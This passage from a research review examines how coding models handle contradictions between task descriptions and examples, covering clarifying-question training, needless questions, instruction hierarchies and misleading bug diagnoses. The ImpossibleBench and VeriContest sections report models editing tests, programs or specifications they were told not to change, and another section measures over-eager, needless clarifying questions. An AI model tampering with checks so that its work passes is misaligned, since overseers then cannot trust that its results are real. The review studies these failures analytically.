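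Larbi and colleagues asked models to label 600 descriptions, some of them correct, as clear or unclear. On a correlation score where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the highest results were 0.47 on HumanEval and 0.45 on MBPP, and the lowest were slightly below 0. Most models identified contradictions more accurately than the other faults. But when asked what was wrong, the models nearly always gave vague or irrelevant explanations, so a correct label was little evidence that a model had found the contradiction.

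The effect of letting models report a problem also varies. GPT-5 passed far fewer impossible tests in ImpossibleBench when it could flag a faulty task, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rarely used the "uncertain" option in *When Specifications Conflict*.

### Training a model to ask

Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025), in *ClarifyCoder*, tried to make asking a habit through training. They define an inconsistent problem formally. Let *R* be the set of requirements and *H* the set of programs that satisfy all of them:

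`H = {h : h satisfies every requirement in R}`

The problem is inconsistent if *H* is empty. They illustrate this with the altered `incr_list`, whose two requirements are "incremented by 1" and `[1, 2, 3] → [3, 4, 5]`.

To create training data, they had Google's Gemini model write ambiguous, incomplete and inconsistent versions of 10,000 APPS problems, along with suitable questions about them. This gave 29,896 samples, roughly a third for each fault. They trained DeepSeek Coder on these samples and tested it on a revised HumanEvalComm, in which they had reworded problems that did not clearly call for a question. Again, a model that asked a question received an answer before writing its program.

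| Fault | Asked, before training | Asked, after | Pass@1, before | Pass@1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | 1.83% | 48.78% | 67.12% | 35.9% |
| Ambiguous | 15.24% | 62.80% | 48.05% | 23.71% |
| Incomplete | 51.22% | 76.22% | 32.33% | 32.41% |

After training, the model produced far more questions about contradictions, but it still produced none for half of them. Another model judged whether each question was relevant and helpful. By that standard, the trained model produced a good question for 36.59% of the inconsistent problems.

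The untrained DeepSeek Coder asked questions about 1.83% of inconsistent problems in Wu and colleagues' study, but 15.03% in HumanEvalComm. HumanEvalComm counted any response without code as a question, while Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini check whether the response asked something. The revised problems may account for some of the difference, but HumanEvalComm's count probably included responses that were not questions.

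The fall in pass@1 is surprising, because the trained model had the answers to its questions. The score fell partly because the untrained model could pass by silently following the description. The trained model may also have been poor at turning an answer into code, since all its new training samples ended with a question. However, neither pass rate for inconsistent problems corresponds to a whole number of the 164 tasks. Wu and colleagues seem to have calculated the rates on smaller sets, perhaps different ones for the two models, so the size of the fall is unreliable.

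### Needless questions

Training a model to ask questions could also make it question clear requests. Wu and colleagues did not count such questions directly. On the original HumanEval, the model's pass@1 rose from 73.62% before training to 74.85% after. If the prompt for this test also invited questions, and questions counted as failures, the trained model asked about at most about a quarter of the clear problems, and probably fewer.

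Okanagan, a system that Wu and Fard built around GPT-3.5, provides clearer evidence of needless questions. It writes a program, looks for questions to ask about the problem, and revises the program if it receives answers. It asked questions on 55.19% of inconsistent problems, nearly ten times as often as GPT-3.5 alone, but pass@1 on them rose only from 53.25% to 57.14%. On the original HumanEval, where a question counted as a failure, pass@1 fell from 65.58% to 27.45%. Wu and Fard attribute the drop to unnecessary questions.

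Models can also flag too many requirements as ambiguous even without any such system. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models a mix of clear and deliberately ambiguous requirements and asked whether each was ambiguous. For one kind of ambiguity, Claude 3.5 flagged 97.0% of the ambiguous requirements, but only 50.8% of the requirements it flagged were ambiguous. With equal numbers of clear and ambiguous requirements, it must also have flagged about 94% of the clear ones. Some of those flags may have been reasonable, because the researchers had removed the input-output examples that might have settled the meaning.

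When conflicts are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms can lead to more needless questions than useful ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 requests contain a conflict, and a model produces a clarifying question for 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Users will get 30 useful questions and 95 needless ones.

Recent benchmarks for missing information have ways to penalise this, which would work for conflicts too. *CONTRA* (2026) calculates the share of a model's questions that were useful, and its total includes questions asked about 80 fully specified tasks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifyCodeBench*, score the number of rounds in a conversation:

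`score = exp(−(n − K)² / (2σ²)), with σ ≈ 0.425K`

Here *n* is the number of rounds the model used and *K* is the ideal number. If both counts include the final round, in which the model writes the program, one extra question halves the score on a task that needed one question and reduces it to about 0.06 on a task that needed none.

Fang and colleagues also found that models with strong coding ability were not necessarily good at asking questions, and that more reasoning improved the code but hardly helped models identify what was missing. They made their 419 tasks by deleting information, so these results may not hold for contradictions, which a model can find by comparing two parts of the prompt.

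ClarifyGPT limits needless questions by asking only when sampled programs behave differently. This check fails when every sampled program is wrong in the same way, which Richter and Papadakis (2026) call detrimental semantic collapse in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3, they found this problem in over 10% of the original MBPP+ tasks and in more than half of the tasks in some deliberately faulty versions. The faults included contradictions, but the figure of more than half is not specific to them.

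Extra samples would not solve this. If *k* independent programs all behave alike, one can be confident at level 1 − δ that the chance of a different program next time is at most ε, provided that

`k ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − ε)`

Twenty-nine programs are enough for 95% confidence that the chance is at most 10%. But they would show only that the model is consistent, and it could be consistently ignoring the conflict.

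With a stated example, the system can check more directly by writing a program from the description alone and running it on the example. If the output differs, the cause may be a bug in the program or a conflict in the specification. The system could then ask the user about the specific discrepancy, such as whether `[1, 2, 3]` should give `[2, 3, 4]` or `[3, 4, 5]`. It would not need to question requests whose examples pass.

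### Description first, tests first or ask

The best reason to follow the description when it conflicts with an example is that the description covers every input, while the example covers only one. A typing error in an example should not change how the program handles all other inputs, but wrong example outputs had that effect on Qwen3.8-27B's programs. The instructions in ImpossibleBench and the grading in HumanEvalComm both treat the description as correct.

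The altered `incr_list` also gives a good reason to trust the tests over the description. Its two examples contain 12 numbers, and each rises by 2. Someone who meant to add 1 would have to make the same mistake 12 times, while someone who meant to add 2 would only have to mistype one digit in the description. SpecFix rewrites descriptions to fit the examples for a similar reason. The argument is weaker if the examples share a source, because an outdated program that added 2 would have produced all 12 numbers from a single mistake. *BeSpec* (2026) also warns that automatically generated tests may be invalid or unrepresentative.

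The argument for asking the user is that only they know which part is wrong, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, studied 341 requests for whole games, small applications and websites. They point out that an early misunderstanding can spread through the design, the code and its tests. Asking questions first consistently improved the written requirements, and it also improved the code. These requests were vague rather than contradictory, but a wrong choice between a description and an example could spread through a project in the same way.

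Whether to ask depends on the cost of a question compared with the expected cost of a mistake:

`ask if P(guess is wrong) × cost of a wrong program > cost of a question`

If tests are right in 68% of conflicts, as in the earlier calculation, a model that always follows them writes the wrong program in the other 32%. Asking the user is then worthwhile if it takes less than about a third of the time needed to fix a wrong program. This is almost certainly true for a website that takes an agent hours to build. It isn't true for `incr_list`, where changing a 1 to a 2 takes about as long as answering the question.

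For short functions, it is usually better for the model to write the program for the more likely reading and tell the user about the conflict. The user gets working code immediately and can correct the choice. HumanEvalComm would count this response as a failure to communicate because it contains code. This approach works only if somebody reads the message, so a model in an automated system that keeps the code and discards the explanation should stop and flag the task instead.

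## What the failures show about following instructions

An input-output example in a prompt is one kind of instruction. When a model writes a program that contradicts an example, the cause may be specific to examples or may affect other instructions too. Experiments with altered tasks, formal specifications, competing messages and mistaken advice help to distinguish these possibilities, although few of them involve input-output examples directly.

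### Familiar tasks with a changed condition

The description of the task about repeated connections could be read in two ways, and DeepSeek-V3 followed the more familiar one. A more serious failure would be to solve the familiar problem when the description explicitly asks for something else. Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) report such cases in *Chain-of-Code Collapse*. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite 100 LiveCodeBench problems, originally from the practice site LeetCode, in several ways. Some rewrites reversed the task, for example from finding a maximum to finding a minimum.

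One problem is to count the passengers older than 60, and the reversed version is to count those 60 or younger. For passengers aged 75, 92 and 40, the right answer changes from 2 to 1. Qwen2.5-Coder still wrote a program that counted the passengers over 60, and it passed because the tests still used the original problem's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote programs that correctly returned 1, so all three programs failed the tests.

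This grading error makes the overall accuracy figures unusable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% on the original problems to 15% on the fully reversed ones, but a program could fail either because it was wrong or because it followed the new instruction. One test's expected answer was wrong for both versions. The original problem was to count pairs of numbers in which the first digit of one and the last digit of the other have no common factor above 1, and the reversed version counted the remaining pairs. The right answers for the test input are 7 and 3, but three of the four models had to return 0 to pass. Roh and colleagues describe the mismatch but still conclude that the models have profound limitations in reversing a goal.

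The individual programs are better evidence, though some have other explanations. One problem asks for a program that doubles numbers to make their bitwise OR as large as possible. (The bitwise OR of two numbers has a 1 in every binary place where either number has one.) With the numbers 12 and 9 and one doubling, the largest result is 30 and the smallest is 25. When the rewritten description asked for the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash's program returned 30. But the researchers had told Llama to change the examples as little as possible in this set of rewrites. If an old example with the answer 30 remained in the prompt, Gemini may have been following that example.

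In another case, the reversed task made little sense. The original task was to find the fewest characters left over when a string is split into dictionary words. The reversed task was to find the most, which is always the whole string, because a program can use no words. Gemini solved the original problem instead. It should have said so, but a programmer might also have suspected a mistake in the request.

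A program can also follow the changed task in some steps and the familiar one in others. In one problem, the program must remove the largest number from each row of a table and add the largest of those to a score. In the reversed version, it must remove the smallest number from each row and subtract the smallest of those. Gemini's program subtracted the smallest of the removed numbers, but it still removed the largest number from each row.

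These cases show that a model can fall back on a familiar task despite an explicit change, but not that models usually do. Three of the four models followed the change in the passenger problem, and AlphaCode almost never solved the original problem when its developers reworded the description to require the opposite.

### Formal specifications

An example states a requirement for one input, while a formal specification states it for every input in logical notation. For the rule "return the last index of the largest value", a simplified version would be:

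```
for all j:           xs[j] <= xs[result]
for all j > result:  xs[j] <  xs[result]
```

The first line requires the result to be the index of a largest value, and the second requires every later value to be smaller. Together they determine the answer for every tie, while the example `largest_index([4, 9, 9, 1]) → 2` determines it only for that list.

In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found that models did worse when such a specification was added to a description, although it should have helped or at least done no harm. They tested ten models on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust. Each problem had an expert-checked formal specification written for Verus, a tool that can prove that a Rust program meets its specification. The table shows pass@1 for five of the models.

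| Model | Description only | Formal specification only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 77.44% | 84.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 77.24% | 80.62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 80.62% | 89.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 82.01% | 83.80% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82.50% | 43.94% | 51.59% |

All ten models did worse with both than with the description alone, even though the second prompt contained everything in the first.

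Some of the additional failures were syntax errors. Verus specifications can use the types `int` and `nat`, which represent whole numbers of unlimited size and exist only for the proof. Executable code must use ordinary fixed-size Rust types such as `i32`. Models often copied `int` or `nat` into the executable code, which then failed to compile even if the algorithm was right.

However, syntax errors explain less than half of Claude Opus 4.7's drop in score. Its percentages work out to 46 failures with the description alone and 195 with both. Of the 195, about 68 had syntax errors, 85 gave wrong outputs and 42 ran out of time. If all 68 programs had compiled and passed, the model would have solved 87.4% of the problems, eight points below its score with the description alone.

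Xie and colleagues suggest that the timeouts came from translating the logic too literally. A program for `largest_index` could follow the specification above by comparing each position with every other. For a list of 100,000 numbers, this could take 10 billion comparisons, while an ordinary search needs only one pass. The literal program would be correct but far too slow for the one-second limit.

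The experiment does not isolate the effect of the formal specification, because the requested output also changed. The model had to write a Rust program when given only a description, but a Verus program that included the specification when given both. Part of the fall may therefore come from the less familiar format. A fairer comparison would ask for the same plain Rust program each time. In the mathematical conflicts, models usually followed equations over plain words, so they do not simply disregard formal notation.

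In another VeriContest task, models received a correct program with its specification and were told to add a proof without changing either. GPT-5.5 changed the program or the specification in about 31% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 25%. The proofs were very hard, and no model completed more than 14% of them. In ImpossibleBench, models also sometimes edited the tests their code had to pass, despite instructions not to.

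### Competing messages

A model may receive conflicting instructions from several sources. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow an order of priority that OpenAI researchers had proposed. The system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions, comes first, then the user's message, the earlier conversation, and the output of any tools. The benchmark has 3,538 prompts covering nine tasks. The table gives each model's average score out of 100 when all the instructions were in one message, when separate messages agreed, and when they conflicted.

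| Model | One message | Messages agree | Messages conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2-72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

In one task, the system message told the model to extract the verbs from a passage, and the user asked for a Spanish translation. Models often just translated the passage. Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes combined the requests and listed the verbs in Spanish, which neither message had asked for.

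Scores depended heavily on the wording and timing of the messages. On this task, models averaged 37.1 when the system message was strict and the user's was mild, but 9.3 when the user's was the strict one. In conversations about formatting rules, the average was 59.5 when only the earlier turn conflicted with the system message and 17.7 when the latest user message also did. Following the latest message is often sensible, because people change their minds during a conversation, but it is a problem when a developer wants a rule to hold throughout.

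Telling models the order of priority hardly helped. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 14.0 to 17.1. But in ImpossibleBench, strict instructions to put the description first worked well for GPT-5 on short problems. GPT-5 is a later model, which may explain the difference. The ImpossibleBench instructions were also more concrete. They specified what to do about a faulty test, while Zhang and colleagues gave a general ranking.

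These results apply only indirectly to stated examples. A description and its examples usually appear in the same message, so this order of priority does not determine which the model should follow when they conflict. The scoring also discouraged clarifying questions, which may be the best response to such a conflict. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

In the reversed-label experiments of 2023, larger models adopted the reversed labels more readily, but instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, made models adopt them less readily. How much the examples influenced a model therefore depended on its size and training, which the person writing the prompt does not control.

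### Mistaken advice about a bug

A model can also follow an instruction too readily. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026) gave five models 538 faulty Python programs to repair. Each prompt included the problem statement and either a correct diagnosis of the bug or an incorrect one that confidently attributed the bug to another part of the program. The pass rates below come from the paper's paired results.

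| Model | Correct diagnosis | Incorrect diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.1% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5 | 86.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 73.8% | 58.2% |

In one faulty program, a walker on a grid has to turn back at a dead end. The program calls a method named `to_back`, but the programmer misspelled it as `to_backt` in the definition. When Qwen3-Coder received an incorrect diagnosis that placed the bug in the code that handles right turns, it rewrote that code and left the misspelling in place. The resulting program passed 5 of 99 tests, compared with 30 when the model received the correct diagnosis.

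When Jaiswal and colleagues separately asked the models whether the incorrect diagnoses were right, the models mostly answered no. The researchers conclude that models recognise a bad instruction and obey it anyway, which they call blind obedience. But they asked this only about incorrect diagnoses, so a model that rejected every diagnosis would have scored perfectly. The repair prompt also did not ask the models to assess the diagnosis before using it.

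The repair results are less extreme than the name suggests. Every model repaired more than half of the programs despite the incorrect diagnosis, so the models must often have departed from it. Comparing the two columns also exaggerates the harm of an incorrect diagnosis, because a correct one nearly gives away the answer. A better comparison is with no diagnosis. The three open-weight models did worse with the incorrect diagnosis than with none, but GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently did not.

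In a further experiment, the researchers took programs that the incorrect diagnosis had made worse and gave the models new incorrect advice for up to five rounds. Each prompt also included a failing test with its expected output, so the advice competed with something very like a stated example. Many programs never recovered, and the researchers counted every one that still failed as a case of the model following the advice. This overstates obedience, because a program can keep failing even when the model has not followed the advice. In one of the researchers' own examples, the advice in two successive rounds was to change the range of a loop, but Qwen3-Coder left the loop as it was and the program still failed.

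The models also ran with little or no reasoning and a limit of 5,000 tokens per answer. More reasoning did not improve the repairs, but most models then reached the limit before they had written a program. The experiment therefore cannot show what they would do with enough tokens to reason and write a program.

### Rules that fail in combination

Requests for software usually contain several requirements, and a model may follow each one separately but not all of them together. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* tested this with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 on small Python functions. The request for each function left one detail open, and a recorded decision settled it.

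The models nearly always followed a rule that stated a single decision in words. The experiment used only tasks where that decision differed from the model's default behavior. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the rule in 9 of 10 tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 10 of 11. The failures involved a rule that invalid input must raise an exception. For instance, in a function that compared two lists, the model sometimes treated lists of different lengths as valid and returned `False`.

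The same rule also led both models to override another decision. The task was to compute octagonal numbers with the formula *n*(3*n* − 2), and the recorded decision was to preserve the input's numeric type, so an input of 3.5 should give 29.75. With only that decision in the prompt, both models wrote the formula and got 29.75. When the prompt also contained eleven other rules, both added a check that accepted only whole numbers, so 3.5 caused an error.

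The additional rules were removed one at a time to find the cause. Removing the rule on invalid input restored the right answer for both models, and removing any of the other ten did not. The rule listed "type violations" as one kind of invalid input, and the models had counted a decimal number as a type violation. That interpretation is reasonable by itself, since octagonal numbers are normally defined for whole numbers, but the other rule had already allowed decimals.

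In five attempts each, neither model found this conflict when given the text of the rules and asked which existing rules the type-preserving rule contradicted. Running the function on 3.5 exposed it immediately, so the recorded example was useful as a check even though the models had received the decision only in words.

This kind of interference was rare. It affected 3 of 51 combinations of task and model when the prompt contained eleven unrelated rules, and 3 of 51 when the rules were written to oppose the recorded decisions. In a third test, none of 19 decisions failed.

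Requirements can also fail together without interfering, simply because there are more chances to miss one. If a model follows each of *n* requirements with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it follows them all is

`P(all followed) = p^n`

A model with an independent 90% chance of following each of seven requirements has only about a 48% chance of following them all. The same paper cites CIFE, a benchmark with about seven constraints per coding task, on which models had strict adherence rates of 39% to 66%. If strict adherence means satisfying every constraint, success rates of 87% to 94% on each constraint would produce those figures. A low score on a long list of requirements is therefore no evidence that the requirements interfere with one another.

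The models did even better when the decision took the form of an example. Each prompt named the open question and gave one input with its required output. All 210 programs returned that output, whether or not the prompt also contained eleven unrelated rules. Nineteen tasks also tested a second input that was not in the prompt, and every program applied the decision there too. The models did equally well when given a rule in words that stated exactly when it applied.

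This is encouraging evidence about current models, since the examples required something other than the default reading. In the paired tests, Qwen3.8-27B often kept its default reading even when three examples contradicted it. But ordinary examples do not come with a label such as "treatment of a negative radius". The label identified the detail that the example was meant to settle, which the models had to infer in the paired tests.

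### From examples to instructions in general

The failures have different causes and do not suggest a general tendency to disobey. Qwen2.5-Coder counted the passengers over 60 because it gave too little weight to a new instruction, while Qwen3-Coder rewrote the wrong part of a program because it gave too much weight to a bad instruction. Training a model to be more obedient might correct the first mistake but make the second more common. In the octagonal-number failure, both models applied a rule but got its scope wrong.

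We also cannot infer how well a model uses examples from how well it follows instructions generally, because no published study appears to have measured both in the same models and correlated the results. A link is plausible, since both abilities require a model to take every part of a prompt into account, and both probably improve with general capability.

The closest evidence shows that a model can be good at carrying out clear instructions but poor at choosing between conflicting ones. In IHEval, Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the six models in the table when all the instructions were in one message, and lowest when messages conflicted. The correlation between the two scores across those models is only about 0.15, though six models are far too few for a reliable estimate. The reversed-label experiments also show that training models to follow instructions can make them less responsive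 to unusual examples.

A direct study could measure each model's paired rule switching and its score on an established instruction-following benchmark. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, the number of models needed is about

`n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3`

By this formula, the study would need 29 models to detect a correlation of 0.5 and 85 to detect a correlation of 0.3. It would need more in practice, because models from the same family tend to behave alike. It would also have to control for general coding ability, because stronger models could score higher on both measures even if using examples and following instructions were otherwise unrelated.
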